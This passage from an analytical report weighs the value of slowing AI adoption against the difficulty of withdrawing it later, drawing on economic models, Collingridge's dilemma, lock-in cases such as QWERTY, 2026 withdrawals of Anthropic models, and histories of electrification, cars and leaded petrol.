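In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a country that banned the new technology would learn about its dangers as quickly as one that used it everywhere. They chose this assumption mostly for simplicity and acknowledge that early adoption may help people learn. Gans calls the assumption "lab learning" and replaces it with learning by doing, in which the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of the economy that has adopted the technology. That chance rises from zero when nobody has adopted it to certainty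 when everyone has.

If society can undo adoption, this assumption favours speed. It can even justify adopting a technology that looks like a bad bet. In the two-period example, suppose the chance of harm were 30 per cent. Using the technology for one period without knowing whether it was safe would then lose 2 on average. But full adoption in the first period would show whether it was safe, and that knowledge would be worth 7 in the second period, for a total of 5.

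If society cannot undo adoption, the answer is less extreme. Under Gans's rule, a trial on a tenth of the economy has only a one-in-ten chance of revealing a harm that exists. With the original 20 per cent chance of harm, such a trial is worth 2.74 instead of 7.6. Adopting in two-thirds of the economy is best. It is worth 4.67, slightly more than the 4 from full adoption, so irreversibility still calls for a little caution.

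Gans finds that the chance to learn makes an optimistic government more cautious in this case, and can make a pessimistic one bolder. A pessimistic government is one that would refuse the technology if there were nothing to learn. If the chance of harm were 26 per cent, adopting the technology without a trial would lose a little on average, but an irreversible trial on just under half of the economy would be worth about 1.4, because it might show that the technology was safe.

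The argument for fast adoption therefore depends on how much a small trial can reveal. Gans accepts that tests before release work well for drugs, building materials and other physical products, which behave much the same after release. AI is harder to test when people change their behaviour in response to it. A short trial in schools might show that students lose motivation because AI makes it harder to assess them, but end before the benefits of personal tuition appear. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a trial but change how people behave once everyone uses it.

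Some of the shared risks in premise 3 seem to support Gans, since a trial in ten hospitals would not show what happens when three hundred lose access to the same model on the same day. But a list of which hospitals use which model is enough to predict that without an experiment. Small trials can also be informative, as the Norwegian colonoscopy trial was with only 13 doctors. The rule that using AI in a tenth of the economy reveals only a tenth of the harms is probably too pessimistic for harms to individual users, and more realistic for changes in how people deal with one another.

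### Learning by doing and by waiting

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning. In its model, a company decides in each period how far to scale up a technology, and can never scale it back. The company learns from the scale it has reached and from the passage of time. It takes too many risks because it suffers less of the harm or captures more of the gains than society as a whole. It may also know things that the regulator doesn't.

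Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a regulator can protect society by limiting how far a technology may scale up in each period and adjusting the limit as evidence comes in. Whatever the company knows, society does at least as well on average as if the regulator had chosen the pace itself. This is because the company may stay below the limit to keep its options open, and since it worries less about harm than society does, any caution it finds worthwhile also benefits society. They also show that, of all the rules with this guarantee, this is the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon later.

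The result depends on the assumptions that scaling up is irreversible and that companies err only by taking too much risk. A speed limit does not help if companies are too cautious. The theorem also does not give a number for the limit, which depends on what the regulator expects to learn.

The model also allows for harms that appear only after prolonged use. Loss of skill is probably one of them. Five years of AI use in a hundred hospitals could reveal harms that a month of use in a thousand would not. For such harms, a larger trial adds exposure without adding much knowledge. In the two-period example, if an irreversible trial on a tenth of the economy is enough to reveal the harm, expanding the trial to half the economy lowers its value from 7.6 to 6. This is the best case for premise 4, because we learn nothing by waiting without using the technology, and using it more widely doesn't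 speed up the learning.

Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and companies have learned a lot by building them. They do not conclude that governments should have slowed AI already.

The sooner a harm would have appeared, the more those quiet years count as evidence against it. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, where a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, three quiet years lower its probability only from 20 per cent to about 18. If the average were one year, the same three years would lower the probability to about 1 per cent. The record since 2023 is therefore much more reassuring about sudden, obvious failures than about slow changes in skills, jobs or political power.

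Koh and Sanguanmoo also extend their model to cases where a dangerous technology can become safe as people develop laws, institutions or safety techniques. This adjustment may be slower once the technology operates at a large scale, in which case waiting has value even if nobody learns anything. But they assume that someone is working on the problem. American legislatures made little progress on compensation for industrial accidents between 1870 and 1910, and another forty years at that pace would not have helped much.

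### The cost of delay

One objection to slowing adoption is that delay also harms people. If an AI system for reading scans would save a thousand lives a year, a country that postpones it for three years to study its side effects loses three thousand people it could have saved. Regulators may give these deaths too little weight because nobody can identify the people who died because of the delay. Delay also costs income, which matters most to the poor.

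The two-period example already counts this loss. The objection still holds if the country can undo adoption quickly and cheaply, because early use then brings benefits and the damage is limited. It also holds if nobody uses the delay to learn or prepare. Even when adoption is irreversible, waiting without learning anything is worth 2, while adopting at once is worth 4. A pause with no research programme and no plan for new safeguards is therefore hard to defend.

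Whether waiting is better also depends on the size and probability of the harm. In the example, if people learn with time and cannot reverse adoption, waiting is better only when the chance of harm is above one in seven. At 10 per cent, adopting at once is worth 12 and waiting is worth 9. A smaller harm raises the threshold, so a government has less reason to wait if it could reduce the damage afterwards, for example with better cyber-security or support for people who lose their jobs. Gans makes a similar point, and Acemoglu and Lensman accept that faster adoption can become optimal if regulation prevents misuse.

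Whether a country should wait also depends on how long it would take to learn if the technology is harmful. Suppose that the technology lasts ten periods instead of two, that adoption is irreversible, and that the chance of harm is only 5 per cent. Adopting at once is worth 80. If learning the truth takes one period, waiting is worth 85.5, so the country should wait. If it takes two, waiting is worth 76, so the country should adopt at once.

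All these calculations treat a large loss as no worse than several small ones that add up to the same amount. People who dislike risk will accept more delay than the averages suggest, especially if the possible harm is a catastrophe society could not recover from. Acemoglu and Lensman cite the economist Charles Jones, who found that the case for using a technology that might cause human extinction depends crucially on how much people dislike risk. For ordinary harms such as a spell of unemployment or a wave of fraud, the averages are a reasonable guide.

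Whether to delay adoption can depend on how a model is used. The benefits lost by waiting are a strong objection to delaying a scan-reading system that works alongside radiologists who keep reading scans themselves, because the hospital could switch it off tomorrow. The objection is weaker if the system replaces the radiologists, even if it reads scans equally well, because the hospital might be unable to hire them back.

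## Why a widely used technology is hard to withdraw

The value of waiting before adopting a technology depends largely on how hard it would be to withdraw later. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the historian of science David Collingridge argued that withdrawing a technology tends to become harder just as the reasons for doing so become clear.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, writes that Collingridge began with two conditions for avoiding a technology's harms. Somebody must know about the harm, and it must still be possible to change the technology. The two conditions rarely hold at the same time. At first a government could easily change the technology but knows too little about the consequences to justify intervening. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and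 slow".

Collingridge used the car as his example. In 1908, engineers and lawmakers could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but they could not have foreseen the air pollution. Today the pollution is easy to measure, but cars are hard to change because suburbs, supermarkets and working hours are planned around driving. Collingridge called this dependence entrenchment, which is much the same as entanglement.

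*Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that many effects of a technology become evident only once people have deployed it at scale and built it into social and economic life. The same process often reveals these effects and makes people dependent on the technology, as in Gans's model of learning by doing.

Collingridge's remedy was to prefer "corrigible" decisions, whose mistakes people can discover and correct quickly and cheaply. Croy objects that corrigibility costs money, and that someone who can foresee nothing has no way to decide how much to spend on it. In 1908, for example, nobody could have set a sensible budget for monitoring air pollution they didn't expect. Croy thinks prediction comes in degrees. A company launching an electric car in 1990 could foresee its effects far better than a carmaker could in 1908.

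AI is closer to the electric car in some respects. People already know from autopilots and cloud computing to expect lost skills and shared outages, so they can look for these problems before AI becomes entrenched. The dilemma applies more strongly to harms that nobody has thought of yet.

It also leaves open how much going back would cost, and the case for caution depends on that cost. In the two-period example, if people learn about the harm as time passes, waiting is better than adopting immediately only when going back would cost more than a whole period's benefits.

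### Increasing returns

One cause of entrenchment is that many technologies become more valuable to each user as more people use them, which economists call increasing returns. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. If one side gets ahead by chance, everyone soon joins it. Once they had settled on a side, a small payment to individual drivers would not persuade them to switch, because nobody wants to drive against everyone else. The government would have to move everybody at once, as Sweden did in 1967.

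Drivers on an island lose nothing by ending up on one side of the road instead of the other, but some choices between technologies matter more. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) describes people choosing one after another between technologies A and B, when the payoff from each depends on how many have already chosen it. The technology they end up with can be worse than the alternative. Puffert reproduces the numbers in *Path Dependence*.

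| People who have already chosen it | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 30 | 13 | 13 |
| 60 | 16 | 22 |
| 90 | 19 | 31 |

The first person would get 10 from A and 4 from B, so chooses A. The second has even more reason to choose A, because A's payoff has risen slightly while B's is still 4. After a hundred people have chosen, A pays 20 and B still pays 4. Each person made the best choice available at the time, but together they would have gained about a quarter more if they had all chosen B.

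With the same numbers, changing course costs more the longer a government waits. At the start, a government that wanted people to choose B would have to compensate the first 20 of them, at a total cost of 63. After that, people would choose B without compensation. If the government waited until a hundred people had chosen A, it would have to compensate the next 54, at a total cost of about 435, and the first hundred would still be using A.

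Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, the main critics of this line of research, reply that a company that owned B would have a motive to prevent the bad outcome. It could sell B below cost to the first customers and recover the money later. As Puffert explains, this requires the company to foresee that B will turn out better, and companies often lack that foresight when a technology is new. Collingridge's dilemma starts from the same lack of foresight. The company also needs customers who will pay more for B because they benefit from it themselves. If A's drawback falls on other people, such as patients who never chose the hospital's software, customers have no such reason to pay extra.

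AI has several kinds of increasing returns. A hospital's AI agent for insurance claims becomes more useful as more insurers build systems that can deal with it, and staff who learned to use AI in one job bring the habit to the next. These returns tie people to AI more than to any one model. Most language models accept instructions in ordinary English, so a person can often switch to a rival model and give it the same instructions. An organisation may therefore find it fairly easy to change suppliers but much harder to stop using AI.

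### The dispute over QWERTY

The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) traces the layout to Christopher Sholes, who rearranged the keys of an early typewriter to stop its metal arms from clashing. In 1880 there were probably no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and rival designs soon eliminated the clashing. But when touch typing appeared later in the decade, its teachers used QWERTY. Offices then bought QWERTY machines because trained typists knew the layout, which gave new typists a reason to learn it too.

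David emphasised that manufacturers could change a keyboard cheaply, while typists could not easily relearn their skill. By about 1905 the main makers of rival machines were offering QWERTY too. David concluded that the industry had settled too early on "the wrong system". He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s, which suggested that typists retrained on the Dvorak layout, patented in 1932, would repay the cost of retraining them within ten days of full-time work.

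Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak. According to Puffert, they considered the experiments behind claims of a large advantage for Dvorak dubious, and cited ergonomic studies that put the advantage between 2 and 6 per cent. At 4 per cent, someone who types for two hours a day would save less than five minutes a day. If relearning took a hundred hours, they would need more than five years to recover that time. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, also call the layout's supposed inefficiency a misconception, and partly blame David's article for it.

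Puffert, who worked as David's research assistant on the article, replies that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed David's explanation of how QWERTY first won. They argued that manufacturers could have trained typists on other layouts, but gave no evidence that manufacturers did so when touch typing was new. This criticism is fair, but it defends only David's account of how QWERTY won, not the claim that the world is much worse off as a result.

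Railways show how a technology can stay hard to change even after all its original parts have been replaced. More than half of the world's routes use a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches because the engineer George Stephenson had used it on tramways that served coal mines near Newcastle, although engineers have usually favoured a broader one. None of the original track or trains survives, but the gauge has lasted because railways are replaced piece by piece, and each new piece has to fit the old ones. Similarly, a hospital could replace its AI model every few months and remain just as dependent on AI, because each new model has to work with the same records, rosters and insurers.

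Premise 5 can be true even if keeping a locked-in technology is efficient in the economists' sense. Liebowitz and Margolis hold that staying put is efficient when switching costs more than it gains. A supporter of premise 5 can agree and see this as the problem, since the hospital may be right to keep its agents now even though it would have been better off never buying them.

### Investment, skills and interests

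Suppose the imaginary hospital used to pay its clerks $3 million a year. The agents cost $1 million a year, but their mistakes cost patients another $2.5 million. Including the patients' losses, the clerks cost $500,000 a year less. Going back to clerks would require $5 million for recruitment, training and rebuilt records, so it would take ten years to pay for itself. If the managers expect a more accurate model within three years, they have good reason to keep the agents.

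The hospital should base its decision on the cost of returning, because the money it originally spent on the agents is gone either way. If patients bear the cost of the mistakes, the hospital compares $1 million with $3 million and never considers returning.

Collingridge thought that some kinds of technology make such problems worse. Genus and Stirling list four warning signs in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*: long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Collingridge found them in nuclear power, the space shuttle and high-rise housing. A chatbot subscription in a doctor's office has none of them, and the doctor can cancel it at the end of the month. The data centres that run AI models have all four, and the owner of a half-built one has a strong incentive to finish it and find customers.

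Lost skills also make it harder to go back, because an organization cannot always replace them quickly, even if it has the money. If no college still trains claims clerks, the hospital has to rebuild the training first, and it will need someone who remembers the work to teach it.

The people who gain from a technology also tend to be better organised than those who would gain from its removal. At the hospital, the software company, the consultants who installed the agents and the managers who promised savings all have something to lose if the agents are removed. The patients who were billed wrongly don't know one another. Genus and Stirling describe Collingridge's concern that such groups can avoid criticism where scrutiny is weak, partly because they can afford more expertise than their critics. In the 1930s, for example, one leading scientist's findings came to set a mistaken limit for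 safe exposure to lead.

In Collingridge's view, competition can have a similar effect if rivals all try to perfect the same technology and nobody explores an alternative. But competition also makes any one supplier easier to drop, because its rivals will help customers switch, though only to another AI model.

### Attached users and copies nobody can recall

Users can resist the withdrawal of an AI model even when they have others. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users complained that the new model felt colder, and some wrote that they had lost a friend. Within about a day, Sam Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, and it returned within the week.

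OpenAI had first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT overnight, so the obstacle was not technical. It then waited until February 2026 to retire the model again, explaining that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it on a given day. Users' attachment to GPT-4o delayed its withdrawal by six months but did not prevent it. The delay might have been longer if OpenAI had wanted to remove every chatbot that people could talk to, since those who missed GPT-4o at least had a replacement.

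The maker of an open-weight model cannot withdraw it. In June 2026, the US government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 after learning that users could get around its safeguards and make it find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7, from a family of models that the Chinese company Moonshot AI has released with open weights. If that is right, no order to Anthropic could have stopped people from using AI to find these vulnerabilities.

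A cybersecurity researcher quoted in Jeremy Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it* (2026) said that earlier U.S. efforts to restrict software, such as the limits on exporting encryption in the 1990s, have generally failed.

A ban on an open-weight model would still have some effect, because hospitals and banks mostly obey the law and would stop using the model if a regulator told them to. But copies would remain with people who don't obey the law, including the criminals a ban on a dangerous model would be meant to stop. Withdrawal is therefore a more realistic way to end institutions' dependence on a model than to prevent its misuse.

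### Two withdrawals in 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June 2026. It gave Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. On Friday afternoon, the US government ordered the company to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) put the number of people affected in the hundreds of millions.

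Most users could switch to a slightly weaker model, because the order did not cover Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8. During the suspension, Anthropic trained a filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocks harmless requests more often. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5 returned only for American organisations that the government had approved (ABC News, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm*, 2026).

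This episode resembles the early half of Collingridge's dilemma. The government could remove the models in hours, but it acted on thin evidence. Anthropic complained that the order gave no details and that officials had described the problem only verbally. The company had an obvious interest in saying so. But according to Anthropic, government researchers who later tested the old and new safeguards agreed that they were extremely strong.

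The Pentagon's removal of Claude was much slower. Claude, which the US government had used since 2024, was the first advanced model to run on classified military networks. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company six months to hand over its work to another supplier, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026).

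The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, and American forces used Claude in the campaign. In mid-March the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving those operations to another model (Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026)). Removing Claude took 220 days. The deadline passed in late August, and the Pentagon did not confirm until 5 October that it had stopped using Claude (BBC reporting in MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*).

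| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Claude at the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Time in use before the order | 3 days | More than a year |
| Deadline | Immediate | Six months |
| Who removed it | The supplier, for every customer | The customer, one system at a time |
| What users could turn to | Anthropic's other models, at once | Rival models once approved, or manual work |
| Time taken | Hours | About seven months |

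### What took the Pentagon seven months

Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* cites a source close to Palantir, which runs much of the Pentagon's data software, who said that replacing one model with another is simple. The difficulty was in dealing with everything that people had attached to the model.

The replacement for Claude first needed permission to run on classified networks. Joe Saunders, who heads a government contractor, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months, according to Air Force Times. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official at the research centre CSET, said that even installing Microsoft Office there "takes months and months and months". The military had few approved alternatives, because Claude was the only leading model on its classified networks when the dispute began. Defense One's *It would take the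 Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* explained that this was partly because Claude was the easiest to run on Amazon's cloud, which supplied the largest share of the Pentagon's computing.

The Pentagon uses Maven, a Palantir platform, to organise intelligence. Analysts used it to sort satellite images and drone footage, then passed the results to Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying possible targets, according to the Spanish version of the BBC report in Prensa Libre. Palantir had built many of Maven's automated steps with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Reuters' sources expected Palantir to have to replace Claude and also rebuild parts of the software.

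People had to adjust too. Every model makes characteristic mistakes, and experienced users learn which answers to check. Lauren Kahn worried that staff would keep looking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones. The heaviest users had the most to relearn. Developers risked losing the agents they had built to search large amounts of data, and in some offices people went back to querying data by hand in Excel.

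Some of the delay was deliberate. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to automate their work. Another federal agency's chief information officer planned to do the same, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. This was a reasonable bet. A federal judge in California sided with Anthropic over the wider restrictions on 27 August, and Trump met Dario Amodei twice in the week before the Pentagon's announcement. But on 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's decision to exclude the company, MeriTalk reported. Ten days later, the Pentagon confirmed the end of its use of Claude.

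The timing suggests that some users kept Claude until they gave up hope, but the evidence is weak. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, had already said on 10 September that about 90 per cent of the work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also quotes Michael as saying that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever happened with Anthropic.

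Nobody quoted in these reports said how much of the seven months went on certification, rebuilding, retraining or stalling. This matters for premise 5 because certification and rebuilding would also slow down an organisation that sincerely wanted to withdraw. People who dislike the decision would probably stall less, and few would hold out for a settlement, if they had discovered a serious danger such as Claude leaking military secrets.

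### What the comparison can show

The two cases fit Collingridge's account. Anthropic switched off a three-day-old model in one evening, while the Pentagon took seven months to remove one it had used for more than a year. But other differences between the cases could explain the gap, even if the models' ages had no effect.

The June order took effect at once, whereas Hegseth allowed six months, and organisations tend to use the time they are given. If Hegseth had demanded that Claude be removed by midnight, staff might have managed it by shutting down parts of Maven during a war. The seven months therefore partly reflect how much disruption the Pentagon was willing to accept. The speed of a withdrawal has to be judged together with the disruption it causes, because almost anyone can stop using a technology quickly if they accept enough disruption.

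How quickly a technology can be withdrawn also depends on who has to act. In June, one company made one change, and its customers had no say. At the Pentagon, the customer had to find every use of Claude, and it did not start with a complete list. Defense One reported in February that the Pentagon was asking its commands how much they used Anthropic's products. A supplier could shut down even an old model in an evening, while even a new one could take months to remove if thousands of offices had each installed a copy.

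A better test would compare lightly and deeply integrated uses within one organisation under the same order. If integration caused the delay, the Pentagon should have moved casual chatbot users off Claude first and Maven last. Accounts of Maven's move conflict, and neither is reliable enough to settle the question. Michael said in September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". The BBC's sources said that Claude was embedded in Maven and still in use in late September for intelligence and operations against Iran, and Lauren Kahn attributed the slow removal to that integration. Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had reason to make the change look easy. The BBC's sources included contractors, some of them anonymous, and contractors have often preferred Claude.

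The removal also took seven months, less time than some people had predicted. Saunders thought certification alone could take 12 to 18 months, while Defense One's sources in February gave a range of three months to more than a year. A sceptic could fairly point out that one of the world's most bureaucratic organisations replaced a favourite tool in wartime, missed its deadline by less than six weeks, and suffered no publicly known disaster. By September, Michael was claiming that Maven's users liked the newest version of ChatGPT "a lot better".

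That comparison with ChatGPT shows that the Pentagon gave up little. It replaced one supplier's model with models from OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, and kept expanding its use of AI. One official told Vincent that Claude did in 20 minutes at home what took four hours on government systems. Even if the official exaggerated, the remark suggests why few people at the Pentagon wanted to do without such tools.

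Giving up AI altogether would mean losing more than replacing one model with another, but it might not take longer. The Pentagon would not have needed to certify a replacement or train staff on a new model. Staff could have returned to Excel at once and worked more slowly. In 2026 most of them still remembered how they had worked before 2024. In ten years, many will have joined after AI arrived, and the old procedures may describe software and jobs that no longer exist. A withdrawal in 2026 therefore cannot show how hard one would be then.

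The Pentagon case also lacks the first half of the dilemma, a harm discovered too late, because the dispute between the government and its supplier was over contract terms. The case shows that removing an integrated model takes time and effort, but it does not show whether a government would be willing to remove one after seeing evidence of harm.

### The off switch

Sceptics of premise 5 can take some encouragement from June, when Anthropic withdrew a product from what were reportedly hundreds of millions of people. A company that runs its model on its own servers can remove every copy at once, run a safer version in its place, and restore the original just as quickly. No physical technology can be withdrawn and restored this way. A carmaker that finds a dangerous fault has to ask each owner to bring the car in, and some never do. Countries that phased out leaded petrol and CFCs had to wait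 for old cars and refrigerators to wear out.

A company that discovers a flaw in a centrally hosted model can usually fix it for everyone within days, which makes AI easier to correct than Collingridge's examples. Gans's case for adopting quickly and learning from use is strongest for harms that can be fixed this way.

A supplier can switch off an AI system quickly and completely, but doing so would still harm the people who depend on it. An electricity company can also cut off a whole city in seconds, but the city could not easily give up electricity because people need lifts, refrigerators and hospital equipment. The more a society has integrated AI, the more harm a shutdown would do, and the less willing anyone will be to order one.

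Switching off a model can also affect more people than intended. The June order was aimed at foreigners, but it cut off Americans too, because Anthropic could not tell the two apart. If three hundred hospitals relied on a model with a dangerous fault, switching it off would stop the harm from the fault but disrupt all the hospitals at once. A regulator might therefore leave the faulty model running while the hospitals looked for another.

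Large customers may also insist on copies that their suppliers can't control. Michael told reporters in February that the military could not risk a model that might stop working in the middle of a mission. Any organisation with the same concern has reason to keep the model on its own machines or to choose an open-weight one. Either choice protects it from a sudden cut-off, but also means that nobody else can switch the model off.

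Withdrawing Fable 5 in June was easy mainly because Opus 4.8, from the month before, was still available and could do most of what people had begun to do with Fable 5 in its first three days. As long as suppliers keep an older model running, they can withdraw the newest one with little disruption, however fast they release new models. The older model is harder to withdraw because people have had longer to build on it and may have nothing to go back to except the methods they used before AI.

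## What the record of earlier technologies shows

People have used generative AI widely for only about four years, too short a time to learn what decades of dependence on it would do. Electricity, the car and some once-common chemicals have been in use long enough to show such effects. Useful questions for comparing them are how fast each one spread, when somebody first gave a credible warning of harm, when governments acted, and what made it possible or impossible to go back. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* describes a set of histories of environmental hazards whose contributors were asked similar questions about warnings and responses.

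### Electric motors on old shafts

People who expect AI to take decades to change the economy often point to electrification. According to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983), a factory probably first ran machinery with an electric motor in 1883. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) reports that in 1899 motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, that only 3 per cent of homes had electric light, and that both shares took roughly two more decades to reach half.

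The economic gains came later still. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, report that American manufacturers' output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about thirty years, then by more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned steel shafts along the ceiling of every floor, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. The first owners to buy electric motors mostly used them to turn the same shafts. The machines still had to stand in rows beneath the shafts, and every shaft still turned all day, even when few machines were in use.

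The large gains came from giving each machine its own electric motor. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, in a lighter single-storey building, and alter one department without stopping the others. This usually required a new factory, and few owners wanted to scrap an old one that still worked. In this report's terms, attaching a motor to the old shafts was adoption, and building the new factory was integration.

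The delay also had causes particular to the time. Electricity became much cheaper for factories only after 1914. Mass immigration from Europe then ended, and real hourly wages in industry rose to between 50 and 70 per cent above their level of a decade earlier, which gave employers another reason to reorganise. These causes are hard to separate, partly because the census records of individual factories no longer exist, as *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) points out. The forty-year delay is therefore a poor forecast for AI. The wait could even be longer. David warned that a company's records and procedures do not wear out as an old factory does, so nothing forces the company to redesign them.

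One benefit of the slow pace was that many factories kept their old engines and shafts after buying motors, which may have left them something to fall back on. The duplicate equipment also helped lower output per unit of capital, which fell by nearly a fifth between 1909 and 1919, according to figures that Devine reproduces. It then rose by half in the next ten years, partly because factories got rid of the duplicates.

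Slow adoption also left time for safety rules. Electrical wiring killed people and started fires while it was still rare. In 1889 a lineman, John Feeks, died in the wires above a Manhattan street. Insurers, electrical companies and architects agreed on a national wiring code in 1897, before most American homes had wiring. Of the older technologies, electricity best supports premise 4, because people had time to adjust and used it. Insurers also had a motive to act, because they paid for the fires.

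Electrification still exposed factories to shared failures. Many early factories generated their own electricity, but central power stations had overtaken factory generation by about 1917, and a factory on a regional grid could lose power along with all its neighbours. In November 1965, one badly set relay at a power station in Ontario started a blackout that reached about 30 million people. Nobody seriously proposed giving up electricity, and in 1968, 85 years after the first factory motor, the power companies set up a council to coordinate reliability.

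### The motor car

Henry Ford began selling the Model T in 1908, and by the late 1920s about half of American families owned a car. It was obvious without long study that cars killed people. The first recorded American victim died in 1899 after an electric taxi hit him as he stepped off a streetcar in New York. By 1924 nearly 20,000 Americans a year were dying on the roads, and Herbert Hoover, then commerce secretary, called a national conference on street safety.

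Some people wanted to limit the cars themselves. In 1923 more than 40,000 residents of Cincinnati signed a petition to require every car in the city to have a device that limited its speed to 25 miles an hour. Car dealers campaigned against it and voters rejected it. Cities and states mostly regulated people instead, with driving licences, traffic signals and fines for jaywalking. Congress did not authorise national safety standards for cars until 1966, 42 years after Hoover's conference.

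In the meantime, the US road death rate fell from about 24 per 100 million miles driven in 1921 to 5.5 in 1966, before any national standard had taken effect. Better roads, brakes, drivers and hospitals all helped. But Americans drove about 17 times as many miles in 1966, so annual deaths rose from about 13,000 to about 51,000. A sceptic can cite the falling rate as proof that society adjusts without slowing a technology down, and a supporter of premise 4 can cite the rising total. Both are right about the car, and total harm from AI could rise in the same way if the number of uses grew faster than the risk of each use fell.

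Governments could reduce deaths further without removing any cars, because seat belts, airbags and stronger car bodies fitted into the existing system. The rate is now about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles. Reducing dependence on cars has been much harder because of the entrenchment that Collingridge described.

The Netherlands partly reversed its dependence on cars. More than 3,000 people died on Dutch roads in 1972, many of them children. After protests by parents and the oil crisis of 1973, Dutch governments built cycle paths and slowed traffic in residential streets, and by 2023 yearly road deaths were below 700. The Dutch still own millions of cars. They were also less dependent on them than Americans to begin with, because their towns were compact and many people had never stopped cycling, which fits premise 5.

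The history of the car gives less support to the idea that speed was the problem. Newspapers reported the harm every week, so nobody had to wait for evidence of it. A slower spread would have given Americans more time to choose how to build their cities, but many of them liked the choices they were making.

### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, found that a lead compound stopped petrol from igniting too early in the engine. In 1922, before leaded petrol went on sale, a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would collect along busy streets. Midgley replied that the average street would probably have too little lead to detect, but admitted that nobody had done any experiments. Needleman and Gee trace the next eighty years in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*.

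In 1924, workers who made the lead additive for gasoline began hallucinating and dying, and New York banned leaded gasoline. In May 1925, after a one-day national conference, the company that sold the additive suspended sales until a committee of scientists had studied it. Few technologies get such a pause. The committee had seven months, and it examined 252 garage workers, drivers and factory workers. It found no good grounds for a ban.

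The committee warned in its report that wider use and longer exposure might reveal harms that its study could not, and it urged the government to continue the research. The Public Health Service never did, and for the next forty years the companies that sold the additive or the fuel containing it paid for all the studies of it.

At the conference Emery Hayhurst, a state health official who was also a paid consultant to the company that sold the additive, argued that 27 months of public use should have been enough to reveal any poisonings. Lead builds up in the body over years and does its worst damage to children, in ways that are hard to see in any one child. The lack of visible harm over 27 months was therefore almost no evidence of safety, just as three years without visible harm from AI would be little evidence about slow changes in skills or jobs.

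By 1937 at least 70 per cent of American petrol contained lead. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that the amount of lead in people's bodies was typical of the time but far from natural. Patterson and colleagues later estimated that it was about 600 times the level in pre-industrial people. Our World in Data's *How the world eliminated lead from gasoline* attributes the long delay in removing lead from petrol partly to a lack of real evidence before 1969. Evidence was scarce because hardly any independent researchers had looked for it.

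The US Environmental Protection Agency ordered a reduction in the lead in petrol in 1973. General Motors had already said that it would fit catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases, to meet clean-air rules. Lead ruins converters, so a powerful company now wanted it removed, which strengthened the agency's position. The industry advertised that removing lead would waste a million barrels of oil a day, while the agency estimated 30,000. Between 1975 and 1984, the lead used in American petrol fell by 73 per cent and the lead in the air by 71 per cent.

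Many countries began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s, according to Our World in Data, but ending its use worldwide took decades. Japan was the first to ban it completely, in 1986. Drivers in 117 countries could still buy it in 2002, according to the UN Environment Programme's statement *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021). Nearly every country in sub-Saharan Africa sold it that year, and none did by 2006. Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in July 2021.

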